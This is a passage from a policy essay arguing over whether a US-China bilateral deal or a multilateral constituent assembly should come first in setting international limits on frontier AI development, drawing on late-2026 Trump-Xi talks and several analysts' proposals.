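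In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers the speech and notes that Trump agreed to the warning channel in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

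Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on keeping humans in charge of military AI but otherwise differed. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

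Xi's position sounds more favourable to a charter than Trump's, but he has given up little for it so far. China is behind, so it has more to gain from shared rules, and it has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Trump's position is the clearer obstacle, because an assembly that met in early 2027 would be asking the United States for what he had just rejected.

### Assembly first, or a deal first

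| | Assembly first | US-China deal first |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the main limits | Delegates of many states | Two governments |
| What happens if one power refuses | A charter without much of frontier AI | No deal, or a very weak one |
| What other states can change | Potentially everything | Whatever the two powers leave open |
| Main danger | A strict ban that binds the wrong countries | Two powers protecting their lead |

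Guerreschi now favours the second order. He thinks Xi is unlikely to accept a treaty led by others and that Trump "surely won't". This seems right, and it counts against his original plan even if the suspension rule works as well as it could. The rule reassures each government about its rival, but both would still have to accept a text drafted by countries with far less to lose.

Even a deal between only the United States and China would be hard to reach. Friedman illustrates this with *AI 2040*, a scenario whose Plan A has the two powers slow AI development under close monitoring. Beijing would be drawn to a deal that shared algorithms and gave Chinese companies time to catch up, but Washington would not accept one. If the agreement instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman reports that the scenario's authors individually put the chance of Plan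 A happening at 3–15%, and that in their analysis they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2–8% chance that Plan A happens and survives ten years without serious damage.

Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, and visits to declared civilian data centres, in return for concessions that either side could reverse. MacCarthy and Schonander would start smaller still, with technical experts exchanging methods without negotiating. They warn against repeating the May 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. They think the exchange could grow into a wider international network, but insist that it should never regulate.

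Their caution makes sense for the next few meetings, since neither government is ready to limit training in exchange for the other doing the same. But it would be a poor rule for later, because a network that is never allowed to regulate can't become the first stage of a ban, however much trust it builds.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), the former American officials defend the talks partly because they would show Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support for the dialogue in Congress, but it will make Chinese experts more careful about what they say. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan. Other countries could help by hosting joint tests or supplying inspectors whom neither power employs.

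On balance, a deal between the United States and China should come first, because it could build on existing talks and would cover most frontier computing at once. The main danger is that the two powers would write rules that keep everyone else permanently behind. With the other permanent members' support, they could impose those rules through the Security Council. The countries that make chips and chip-making machines should therefore use their leverage before the two powers settle the terms. They probably can't force either power to join an assembly, but they could refuse to help enforce a bilateral deal unless it set a date for an assembly.

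That later meeting would count as a constituent assembly only to the extent that the other delegates could still change the text against the two powers' wishes. Most likely, the limit on training runs would already be fixed, and the delegates would be free to decide how the organisation chooses its inspectors, settles disputes and shares access to computing power. The meeting would then be a constituent assembly only for those decisions.
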